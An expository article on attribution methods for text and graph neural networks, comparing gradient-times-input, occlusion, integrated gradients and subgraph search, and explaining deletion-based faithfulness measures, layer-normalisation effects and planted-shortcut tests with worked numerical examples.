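# Gradient, occlusion and subgraph-search attribution in text and graph models, and what deletion tests show about them

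## What attribution scores claim, and how removing inputs tests them

Attribution methods are used to explain single predictions of a trained machine-learning model. They give each part of the input a score for how much the model's output depends on that part. The parts are words or fragments of words in a text, and nodes and the edges between them in a graph, such as a molecule or a citation network.

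There are three main families of attribution methods. Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as the numbers representing an input part change. Occlusion removes a part, or replaces it with something neutral, and records the change in output. Subgraph search, used on graph models, looks for a small piece of the graph that accounts for the prediction. Different methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. An ordinary trained model has no known correct attribution to check against, so a common substitute is to delete the parts that a method ranks highest and run the model again.

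### From words and graphs to a prediction

A text classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up an embedding vector for each token, a list of often several hundred numbers that the model learned in training. An encoder such as Google's BERT passes these vectors through a stack of layers that mix information between positions, so that in "not good" the vector at "good" comes to depend on "not". In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) turn an encoder into a classifier in the usual way, by adding one output layer on top and training the whole model on labelled documents.

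The output layer produces a logit for each class, which can be any real number and is higher when the model scores the class as more likely. With two classes, one logit z is enough, and the logistic function p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability. With more classes, the softmax function exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their sum. In the two-class case, a logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, 2.2 gives 0.90, and 4.6 gives 0.99. The curve flattens towards its ends, so the same change in the logit changes the probability less there. If deleting a word lowers the logit by 2.8, a review at 0.90 drops to 0.35, but one at 0.99 drops only to 0.86. Sarpong and Commey explain the logit, whereas the standard deletion measures use the probability, so a word's contribution can look strong on one scale but weak on the other.

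A graph network takes a feature vector for each node (the type of an atom, say) and the set of edges. It works by message passing: in every layer each node collects a message from each of its neighbours, combines the messages by an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum, and updates its own vector. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write the step for a node u with neighbours v as

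new h(u) = UPD( AGG( MSG(h(u), h(v)) over all neighbours v ), h(u) )

where h(u) is the current vector of u. Take three nodes in a row, A–B–C, that hold the numbers 1, 0 and 4, and let each node add its neighbours' numbers to its own. After one round they hold 1, 5 and 4, and after two rounds 6, 10 and 9. A's 6 now contains the 4 that started at C and travelled by way of B. Without the edge between B and C, A would have ended at 2.

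A node's final vector can therefore depend on anything within as many steps of the node as the network has layers. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) call this neighbourhood the node's computational graph in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for explanations of graph networks. To label a node, the network applies an output layer to that node's final vector. To label a whole graph, it first pools all the node vectors into one, for instance by averaging. Edges are awkward inputs because, in the simplest networks, they carry no numbers of their own and only determine which messages are sent, so there is more than one way to remove them.

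### Faithful and plausible explanations

Sarpong and Commey define an attribution as a vector with one number per input feature that divides the credit for a single prediction among the features. Some graph methods return a cruder mask of ones and zeros, which marks each edge as either part of the explanation or not. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. They also warn against reading the scores as causal effects in the world. An attribution describes the model, and a model can predict well from a feature that does not cause the outcome.

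Such scores on text are usually shown as a heat-map, with the important words in darker colours. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat-map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more to the model's decision. They argue that its plausibility, how convincing it looks to people, must be kept separate from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model computed. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when its classifier is right and random punctuation when the classifier is wrong. Users of this system would make better decisions, because silly-looking explanations would alert them to errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output.

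Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Words that people mark as "correct" are no better as a test, because they record what a model ought to use rather than what it does use. This matters when the stakes are high. In their example, a judge who reads a risk prediction with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who gets no explanation.

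They are also wary of judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation compresses what the model does, so it must lose something, and a determined critic can find a counter-example to any method. They ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Deletion tests give roughly this kind of graded measurement.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve

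The two standard measures for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Let x be the full text, r the words that a method scores highest, and p the model's probability for the class that it predicted on the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

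Suppose a classifier gives a short film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Without the top-scored word, "superb", the probability is 0.35, and with "superb" alone it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, which is large because the model's confidence depended heavily on the word. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, which is small because the word alone gives nearly the same probability as the full review. Good explanations score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency, although the name "sufficiency" confuses most people at first.

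The measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the review also contained "wonderful", and either word was enough for the model. Deleting "superb" might then leave the probability at 0.88, for a comprehensiveness of only 0.02, while "superb" alone still gave 0.85. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean either that the method picked an irrelevant word or that the text contains the same evidence elsewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heat-map explanations assume that different parts contribute independently, and two interchangeable words break that assumption.

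Either measure can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident when the supposedly important inputs were removed, which counts against the explanation. Negative sufficiency is harder to interpret. If "superb" alone gave 0.98, sufficiency would be −0.08, which ranks as better than zero even though a score of zero means the fragment reproduces the original output exactly. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) says such cases occur when the explanation filters out unnecessary parts of the input.

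Most methods return graded scores, so someone has to decide how many words count as "top". DeYoung and colleagues first cut at the average length of the human-marked evidence in each dataset. They also vary the cut, removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and averaging the drops. Behind the average lies the deletion curve,

C(k) = p(x without its k top-scored parts), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

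which starts at the original probability and should fall steeply if the ranking is good. In the review with "superb" as its one strong word, C might run 0.90, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 as the first three words go, an average drop of 0.62 over the three deletions.

That figure means little without a comparison, because deleting words at random also does damage. DeYoung and colleagues therefore report every measure for random scores too. On film reviews, with a BERT-based classifier, random scores gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.058. Attention weights, which the model uses to weight positions when it mixes them, gave 0.129. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text, gave 0.187. LIME thus did better than attention under deletion, but attention agreed better with the words that people had marked. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, attention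 scored 0.417 for agreement, LIME 0.280 and random scores 0.259. This reversal is what one would expect if plausibility and faithfulness are different properties.

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, build the random comparison into the measure. For graphs, they delete edges in order of attribution until the prediction changes, up to a limit of 100, and then delete the same number in many random orders. Their score, pertinence, is the share of points at which the attribution's curve lies strictly below a random one, averaged over the random orders. They generated about two million explanations with eight methods and found pertinence severely lacking in several widely used ones, so it is evidently easy to produce a plausible-looking subgraph that does no better than chance.

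### Fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus

Researchers on graph networks arrived at the same pair of measures under other names. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines them as averages over N graphs. For graph G with explanation m, and with f the predicted probability of the class in question,

fidelity-plus = average of [ f(G) − f(G without m) ]

fidelity-minus = average of [ f(G) − f(m alone) ]

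Rathee and colleagues apply ERASER's two formulas to graphs, replacing the words with a set of nodes or edges.

| Operation | Name for text | Name for graphs | Better when | Value for the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-scored parts | comprehensiveness | fidelity-plus | higher | 0.55 |
| Keep only the top-scored parts | sufficiency | fidelity-minus | lower | 0.05 |

Each fidelity measure also has an accuracy version, which records only whether the predicted class changes. The review would score 1 on fidelity-plus and 0 on fidelity-minus. A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.49 would count the same as a fall to 0.02. The survey calls the probability version more sensitive.

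An explanation's size affects its score as much on graphs as on text. *Zorro* (2021) notes that an explanation consisting of the entire input gets the top fidelity-plus score, since removing it leaves nothing. Its fidelity-minus is exactly zero, since keeping the entire input changes nothing. The 2020 survey therefore recommends comparing methods only at equal sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. Even at equal sparsity, scores are not comparable between datasets. When explanations left out 70 per cent of the graph, random attributions had a fidelity-plus of 0.12 on BBBP, a set of real molecules, and 0.49 on BA-2Motifs, a synthetic set. A method that scored 0.40 would be well above chance on BBBP but below it on BA-2Motifs.

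Names and signs vary between papers, so readers have to check both when comparing results. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* calls the two measures "fidelity comprehensiveness" and "fidelity sufficiency". *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) defines a "degree of sufficiency" that rises as explanations improve, whereas ERASER's sufficiency falls, and pairs it with a "degree of necessity" for removal. Chrysostomou and Aletras use a different removal measure, the fraction of tokens they have to delete before the predicted class changes, where lower is better. The averages also differ. Taken literally, ERASER's formula includes the point where nothing has been removed and divides by six, while the one in *BAGEL* divides by five, so identical drops give a comprehensiveness one sixth smaller in ERASER.

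### Erasure that produces scores and erasure that grades them

Researchers remove inputs for two purposes, which are easy to confuse. Occlusion produces an attribution by deleting each word in turn and taking the drop in output as that word's score. A deletion test uses removal to grade an attribution, whatever method produced it. Chrysostomou and Aletras describe both within a few pages, the first as a way to compute importance and the second as a way to evaluate it.

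When an attribution method scores inputs with the same operation that the deletion test uses, the test result is partly fixed in advance. Suppose the test removes each method's top-ranked word and measures the drop in a probability, and occlusion scores every word by removing it in the same way and measuring the same drop. Occlusion's top word is then by definition the one whose removal causes the largest drop. Other methods, such as gradient-times-input, which multiplies a word's embedding by the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding, can at best tie with occlusion on this test.

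The guarantee no longer holds for two or more words, because removing one word can make another more important, as with "superb" and "wonderful". Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, identify this as the weakness of occluding one word at a time. They also try a remedy from Zhou and Shah, which searches for the removal order that scores best on the deletion test. That order gives a fair indication of which deletions reduce this model's performance fastest, but its high score is not independent evidence, because the search optimised for it.

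The same caution applies to their main comparison. Across 16 datasets, Madsen and colleagues generally found methods that use masking more faithful than gradient methods. They had trained the models to handle masked words, because masked text would otherwise differ from the training data. The result is good evidence about which scores predict the effect of masking, but weaker evidence about faithfulness in general, because the test was based on the same quantity that the masking methods measure.

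### Planted evidence and known rules

Two other kinds of evidence avoid this circularity. In planted-evidence tests, researchers add an artificial cue to the training data, such as a nonsense word that appears only in positive reviews, train a model that comes to rely on it, and check whether an attribution method ranks the cue first. Rathee and colleagues do this on graphs. They pick nodes that a network mislabels, connect each to training nodes that share its true label, and retrain the network. If it then labels a node correctly, the added edges, called decoys, are very probably the reason, so a good explanation should contain them.

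Many graph benchmarks lack that check. Their designers generate graphs whose labels depend on a small pattern, or motif, and mark an explanation as correct if it recovers the motif. But the network may have learned a different rule, such as a shortcut, and a method that faithfully reported that rule would fail the benchmark. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) warns that the network may rely on a variant or a correlate of the motif, and Nerini and colleagues drop planted motifs from their evaluation for the same reason.

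Zhang and colleagues point out that high fidelity to the model does not show that an explanation has found what generates the label. For a chemist looking for the active part of a molecule, failing to find it may matter more than low fidelity. But this objection applies as much to the model as to the explanation, because a faithful explanation of a network that relies on a spurious pattern has to include that pattern.

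The clearest evidence comes from models whose rule is known, either because someone set the weights by hand or because tests have established what the trained network computes. Researchers can then check whether an attribution is right by comparing it with that rule. Such models are small or artificial, and the results may not carry over to others. According to Madsen and colleagues, both planted-cue studies and studies that retrain models after deletion have concluded that a method's faithfulness depends on the model and the task.

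## A network small enough to work by hand: when gradient-times-input equals occlusion

When a model is a formula with one or two inputs, anyone can compute its attributions by hand and see where two methods differ. Gradient-times-input and occlusion give the same scores on a linear model. On other models they can differ, by an amount that depends on how the output curves as part of the input shrinks to zero. These small formulas also show why gradient methods have problems on transformers, the architecture behind BERT and today's language models.

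### Formulas, origins and costs

Let f(x) be the output to explain, usually the logit of one class, and let the input x consist of parts x₁, …, xₙ. In a text classifier each part is the embedding vector of one token. Write gᵢ for the gradient of f with respect to part i, which is a vector holding the slope of f in each of that part's numbers, and bᵢ for the baseline that stands for "nothing there". A dot between two vectors means multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. Then

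gradient saliency = size of gᵢ

gradient-times-input = xᵢ · gᵢ

integrated gradients = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · [ average of gᵢ at the points b + α(x − b), for α from 0 to 1 ]

occlusion = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

Gradient saliency and occlusion both come from work on images. Simonyan and colleagues introduced saliency maps in 2014, using the absolute value of the gradient. In the same year, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey patch across a picture and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed with the patch's position. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traces gradient-times-input to a 2014 paper by Denil and colleagues on extracting salient sentences from documents. In 2016, Li and colleagues applied gradient saliency to language in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* and occlusion in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation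 Erasure*. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

Gradient saliency and gradient-times-input each take one forward pass and one backward pass, however long the text is, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every part. Integrated gradients repeats this at many points between the baseline and the input, typically 20 to 300 according to Sarpong and Commey. Occlusion uses no gradients, but it takes one forward pass per part plus one for the intact input. A 30-token sentence therefore takes 31 forward passes, which is less computation than integrated gradients with 50 steps, while a 500-token review takes 501. On images, where the parts are pixels, methods of this kind can take hours for one picture.

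### Why the scores agree on a linear model

Take a linear model with a zero baseline:

f(x) = c + w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + wₙ·xₙ

The gradient with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ at every point, so gradient-times-input gives wᵢ·xᵢ. Integrated gradients averages this constant gradient, so it also gives wᵢ·xᵢ. Occlusion subtracts the output without part i from the full output, which cancels every other term and leaves wᵢ·xᵢ. Gradient saliency differs because it gives the size of wᵢ and ignores xᵢ.

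Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove this equivalence and illustrate the exception with two investments. Suppose someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment, but $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the first. Gradient saliency measures the return on an additional dollar, while the other methods measure how much each investment contributed to the total.

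The agreement between gradient-times-input and occlusion depends on the zero baseline. If occlusion replaces a token with a mask vector m instead, the token's occlusion score becomes wᵢ·(xᵢ − m). With single numbers w = 2, x = 3 and m = 1, occlusion gives 4 and gradient-times-input gives 6. Multiplying the gradient by xᵢ − m instead of xᵢ restores the match. In a model that adds up word vectors, all the wᵢ are the same, so the two scores differ by the same amount, w·m, for every token, and both methods still rank the tokens in the same order.

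The equality between the two methods also depends on explaining the logit rather than the probability. If one word supplies all of a logit of 4.6, both methods give that word a score of 4.6. If we explain the probability instead, removing the word lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.50, so the occlusion score is 0.49, but gradient-times-input gives only about 0.05 because the logistic curve is nearly flat at a logit of 4.6.

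Some trained text classifiers are nearly linear. Ancona and colleagues trained a shallow network on IMDB film reviews, with an embedding layer and one hidden layer of 250 units. All the attribution methods they compared gave equivalent scores on it, which means that each word contributed almost independently of its context. They also trained an LSTM, which reads the words in order and uses multiplicative gates. It reached the same accuracy, 87.3 per cent, but the methods no longer agreed, so a model's accuracy doesn't indicate whether the methods will agree on it. For graphs, *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves a matching equivalence for linear networks when an edge is removed from one layer at a time.

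### The curvature term

In a nonlinear model, the gradient changes as a part is removed. We can remove part i gradually by replacing xᵢ with αxᵢ and lowering α from 1 to 0, with the other parts fixed. Ancona and colleagues point out that occlusion with a zero baseline equals xᵢ times the average gradient as α falls. Gradient-times-input uses only the gradient at the start, where α = 1.

The difference between them follows in two steps. Let Hᵢ be the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the numbers in part i. Near the input, the gradient at αxᵢ is approximately gᵢ − (1 − α)Hᵢxᵢ. The average of 1 − α between 0 and 1 is one half, so

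occlusion = xᵢ·gᵢ − ½ xᵢ·(Hᵢxᵢ) + higher-order terms

This is the Taylor expansion of f around the actual input, evaluated at the point where part i is missing. (Sarpong and Commey describe gradient-times-input as a Taylor term around the origin, but its gradient comes from the actual input.)

The function f(x) = x(1.5 − x) has no terms above second order, so the formula is exact. At x = 1 the output is 0.5 and the slope is 1.5 − 2x = −0.5, so gradient-times-input is −0.5. The second derivative is −2 everywhere, so half the curvature term is −1. Occlusion is therefore −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5, which matches the direct calculation f(1) − f(0) = 0.5. The two results have opposite signs, but both are correct. The function peaks at x = 0.75, so increasing x slightly from 1 would lower the output, and removing x would lower it too, from 0.5 to 0.

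For a function of one input, integrated gradients always equals occlusion when both use the same baseline, because the average slope between 0 and x, multiplied by x, is f(x) − f(0). In practice, a sum over a limited number of points approximates the average, and too few steps can give even the wrong sign. The summation formula in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* takes the slope at the end of each step. With one step it reproduces gradient-times-input, which is −0.5 here. Two steps give 0, ten give 0.4, and fifty give 0.48.

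The expansion for part i contains only derivatives within that part, so interactions between parts do not by themselves make gradient-times-input differ from occlusion. For example, suppose f = ab and a = b = 1. Each slope is 1, so gradient-times-input gives each input a score of 1. Occlusion gives the same scores, because removing either input lowers the output by 1. Each method's scores add up to 2, although the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5, because each slope rises linearly from 0 to 1 along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

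Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so their output consists of linear pieces joined at kinks. The second derivatives are zero away from the kinks, so any difference between gradient-times-input and occlusion comes entirely from kinks crossed as the input is removed. For example, ReLU(a − b) equals 1 at a = 3 and b = 2. Gradient-times-input gives a score of 3 to a, but reducing a to 0 lowers the output by only 1, because the output reaches 0 when a falls to 2 and stays there.

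### Saturation

A model is saturated in an input when the input has already had its full effect, so small changes to it don't change the output. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient-times-input, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients and occlusion both give x an attribution of 1.

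Feeding a second input into the same unit gives f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which equals min(1, a + b). At a = b = 1, the sum is 2 and f is flat, so gradient-times-input gives 0 to both inputs. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion also gives 0 to both. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5, because each slope along its path is 1 until the sum reaches 1, at the halfway point, and 0 afterwards.

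These two inputs stand for "superb" and "wonderful" in the film review. No pair of scores can match both the single removals and the joint removal, because the first requires each score to be 0 and the second requires them to add up to 1. Zero is the right score for a reader who wants to know whether the model would have decided otherwise without "superb", but 0.5 each is more useful to one who wants to know where the positive verdict came from.

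Gradient-times-input matches occlusion here only by coincidence. At a = 2 and b = 0.5, the function is still flat, so both gradients are 0, but removing a now lowers the output to 0.5. Integrated gradients assigns 0.8 to a and 0.2 to b.

| Function and input | Gradient-times-input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Cost of removing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b at (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 3 |
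| x(1.5 − x) at 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ab at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| ReLU(a − b) at (3, 2) | 3, −2 | 1, −2 | 3, −2 | 1 |
| min(1, a + b) at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| min(1, a + b) at (2, 0.5) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1 |

Integrated gradients is the only method in the table whose scores always add up to the drop in output when all inputs are removed. This property, completeness, holds for any smooth function and any baseline. It constrains only the total, so it does not guarantee that the total is divided well among the inputs.

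### Features in isolation and features in groups

Ancona and colleagues proposed sensitivity-n to measure how well attribution scores account for groups of features. An attribution satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the scores in the set add up to the change in output when all n are replaced by zero. Occlusion satisfies this for n = 1 by construction. Integrated gradients satisfies it when n is the total number of features, which is the completeness property. They prove that the methods they compare satisfy it for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

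For the cases in between, they drew 100 random sets of features of each size from an input and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the actual change in output. They averaged the results over about a thousand inputs per dataset. The models were small image classifiers, the larger Inception V3 image network, and the two film-review classifiers. In every experiment, occlusion's correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients or a related method for capturing the combined effects of many features.

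In one of Ancona and colleagues' examples, a picture of a handwritten zero, integrated gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle of the digit and occlusion did not. When they deleted pixels in the order given by each method, occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. They suggest that no single white pixel in the middle matters much while its neighbours are present, but that deleting several together lowers the score.

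Occlusion does well on single features partly because the test replaces features with zero, just as occlusion does. Its decline on larger sets is more informative, because the test's design didn't guarantee it. The experiments date from 2017, before BERT. On Inception V3, all the gradient methods were poor at predicting even whether a feature raised or lowered the output. In some smaller networks, such as one for handwritten digits, gradient-times-input tracked occlusion better than the other gradient methods did, which suggests that the curvature term was small there.

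### What happens when the whole input is rescaled

Whether gradient-times-input adds up to the output depends on how the output responds when every input is multiplied by the same positive number c. Suppose that this multiplies the output by c to the power k. Euler's theorem, as *Robust Training of Neural Networks Using Scale Invariant Architectures* (2022) states it, then gives

x₁·g₁ + x₂·g₂ + … + xₙ·gₙ = k f(x)

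In the product ab, doubling both inputs quadruples the output, so k = 2 and the scores add up to twice the output. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a ReLU network without bias terms has k = 1, because rescaling its input does not switch any unit on or off. Its gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, so gradient-times-input and integrated gradients are equal and both are complete. ReLU(a − b) in the table is such a network, so gradient-times-input can be complete for a nonlinear model, contrary to what Sarpong and Commey write.

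Transformers bring in the case k = 0, through a component called layer normalisation. It takes one token's vector, subtracts the mean of its numbers, and divides by their standard deviation:

LN(x) = (x − mean) / √(variance + ε)

A learned rescaling and shift usually follow. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Doubling the vector doubles the numerator and the denominator, so the result hardly changes.

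A simplified version with two inputs, f = a / √(a² + b²), shows the effect. At a = 3 and b = 4, the output is 3/5 = 0.6. The slope in a is 16/125 and the slope in b is −12/125, so gradient-times-input gives 0.384 to a and −0.384 to b. The scores sum to zero whatever the output is. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove the general result for layer normalisation, where the total approaches zero as ε does.

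A short derivation extends this to rankings. If f(cx) = f(x) for every positive c, then the gradient at cx is the gradient at x divided by c. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (2022) proves this step for a network's weights, and the algebra is the same for its inputs. Now compute integrated gradients from a zero baseline in K equal steps. At step k the input has shrunk to k/K of its size, so its gradient is K/k times as large. Averaging over the steps gives

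integrated gradients = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K) × gradient-times-input

Integrated gradients multiplies every token's gradient-times-input score by the same positive number, so it ranks the tokens identically and its scores also sum to zero. With 50 steps the multiplier is 4.5, and a and b in the example get 1.73 and −1.73, although the function's output always stays between −1 and 1. With 300 steps the multiplier is 6.3, so adding steps only makes the scores larger in magnitude.

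Completeness still holds for the exact integral, which adds up to f(x) − f(0) when ε is positive. But nearly all of the change in output happens in a tiny interval next to zero, where the vector is small enough for ε to matter, and evenly spaced steps skip that interval. A user can detect the failure by comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(0).

The derivation requires that the input reach the rest of the model only through the normalisation. In many current language models, a residual connection also carries the unnormalised vector around the layer and adds it back afterwards. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) attributes the loss of invariance to residual connections and bias terms, though a bias matters here only if the model adds it before normalising. It also finds that trained transformers partly compensate by producing attention outputs much larger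 than the vectors that bypass them. The zero sum is therefore at best an approximation in such models.

BERT does meet the condition at its input, because it adds a word vector, a position vector and a segment vector for each token and normalises the sum straight away, with no bypass. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that layer normalisation acts on each token separately. Rescaling a single token's summed vector therefore leaves the output unchanged. By the same derivation, the gradient-times-input score of every token, and not only their total, is zero apart from the effect of ε, so any ranking of the tokens is close to numerical noise. Multiplying the gradient by the word vector alone avoids this, since the position and segment vectors are not rescaled with it.

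Gradient saliency has a different problem in that it favours tokens with short vectors. *Observable Propagation* (2023) shows that the gradient through a layer normalisation is inversely proportional to the length of the input vector, so halving a token's vector doubles its saliency without changing the output.

Occlusion avoids the cancellation because it replaces a vector instead of rescaling it. In the two-input example, removing a lowers the output from 0.6 to 0, and removing b raises it from 0.6 to 1, so the scores are 0.6 and −0.4. Normalisation is an extreme form of saturation. The output stays constant as the input shrinks towards zero, then jumps when the input reaches zero, and no derivative at the original input can predict that jump.

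### Conservation in transformers and how researchers restore it

Ali and colleagues studied the same problem layer by layer. They ask of each component whether the scores of its inputs add up to the scores of its outputs, a property they call conservation. For layer normalisation they prove that

sum of input scores = [ ε / (variance + ε) ] × sum of output scores

If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, only a hundred-thousandth of the total gets through.

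Attention also breaks conservation, because an attention head computes its weights from the same token vectors that it then mixes. The input enters twice, in the weights and in the vectors they multiply, much as in the product ab, where gradient-times-input credited both factors in full. Mehri and colleagues prove this doubling for products in general. The excess in attention usually differs from a doubling, and under a simplifying assumption Ali and colleagues show that it depends on the covariance between the token vectors and the matching scores that determine the weights.

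One experiment compared the sum of the gradient-times-input attributions with the model's output on film-review sentences and on handwritten digits represented as graphs. On the digits, the sum was almost anticorrelated with the output. It tended to be lower when the model's score for the class was higher, so these attributions cannot be read as shares of the prediction.

Their repair leaves the prediction unchanged. During the backward pass, they treat the attention weights and the denominator of each layer normalisation as constants, then compute gradient-times-input as usual. This makes every repaired component linear for the gradient calculation. The method takes no longer than ordinary gradient-times-input and is often faster.

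The test on text replaced every token with an "unknown word" token, then restored the real tokens in order of their scores while tracking the probability of the correct class. A similar test on molecule graphs used nodes instead of tokens. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

| Method | SST-2 (film-review sentences) | IMDB (film reviews) | Tweets (hate detection) | BACE (molecules) |
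|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.640 | 0.624 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 | 0.646 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 | 0.645 |
| Normalisation denominators held constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 | 0.702 |
| Both held constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 | 0.707 |

Most of the gain comes from layer normalisation. Holding the attention weights constant adds little, and on its own it slightly lowers the scores on IMDB and BACE. Unrepaired gradient-times-input is also much better than random on the text datasets, even though it violates conservation. The test depends only on the order of the attributions, so they don't need to add up to the right total.

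Restoring the sum does not make the scores faithful, because the repair discards real effects. If a model computes ab, with a standing for the attention weight, holding a constant gives a score of 0 to a and 1 to b. These scores add up to the output, but removing a would still lower the output by 1. In a / √(a² + b²), holding the denominator constant gives 0.6 to a and 0 to b, which is also the correct total. But b lowers the output from 1 to 0.6 through the denominator alone, and its score no longer reflects this. In a transformer, a word that matters mainly because it directs attention to another word would lose credit in the same way.

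Evidence from image transformers is less favourable to the repair. Mehri and colleagues deleted image patches in order of their scores and measured how fast accuracy fell, on a scale where higher is better. Averaged over four datasets, random order scored 26.9, gradient-times-input 37.0 and integrated gradients 36.6. Ali and colleagues' method scored 33.9, below unrepaired gradient-times-input. Mehri and colleagues' own version, which also treats parts of the activation functions as constants, raised gradient-times-input only to 38.1, and on a set of medical X-rays lowered it from 25.5 to 21.6. The same changes raised the score of another method, which adds up gradient-times-input scores from every layer and includes the bias terms, from 48.1 to 62.8. The X-ray result contradicts their description of the improvement as universal.

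Holding the denominator constant has nevertheless remained common. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) confirms that the rule amounts to gradient-times-input on a modified backward pass, and both *Playing the network backward* and *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image transformers, build on it. Methods differ more in how they treat the attention weights. *Playing the network backward* and *HiLRP* hold them constant, whereas AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) also passes credit through the calculation that produces them. In Mehri and colleagues' comparison, AttnLRP scored 40.6, ahead of both the original repair and plain gradient-times-input.

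## Text classifiers with planted evidence

Researchers can't work out the correct attribution scores for a trained text classifier by hand, as they can for a short formula, but they can learn part of the answer by planting a cue in the training data. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* to compare four groups of attribution methods. They found that gradient-times-input worked well on one kind of network but badly on BERT, where gradient saliency was almost perfect.

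The test imitates a debugging problem in which a developer wants an attribution method to expose shortcuts. A shortcut is a rule that a model picks up from its training data but that fails when the data change slightly. For example, BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". But attribution methods can contradict each other. In one film-review sentence, gradient saliency gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, gradient-times-input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle.

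### Three planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues built three rules from tokens that occur nowhere in the original data:

- **Single token:** the token #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two-token rules resemble natural shortcuts such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone doesn't indicate the review's sentiment. The researchers planted each rule in three datasets: SST-2 (film-review sentences of about 20 tokens), IMDB (reviews about ten times as long) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of them toxic). To make a synthetic example, they took a text from the dataset, inserted the special tokens at random positions, and set the label by the rule. These examples enlarged each dataset by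 20 per cent. For the two-token rules, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts and kept the original labels, so that the tokens also appeared outside the synthetic examples.

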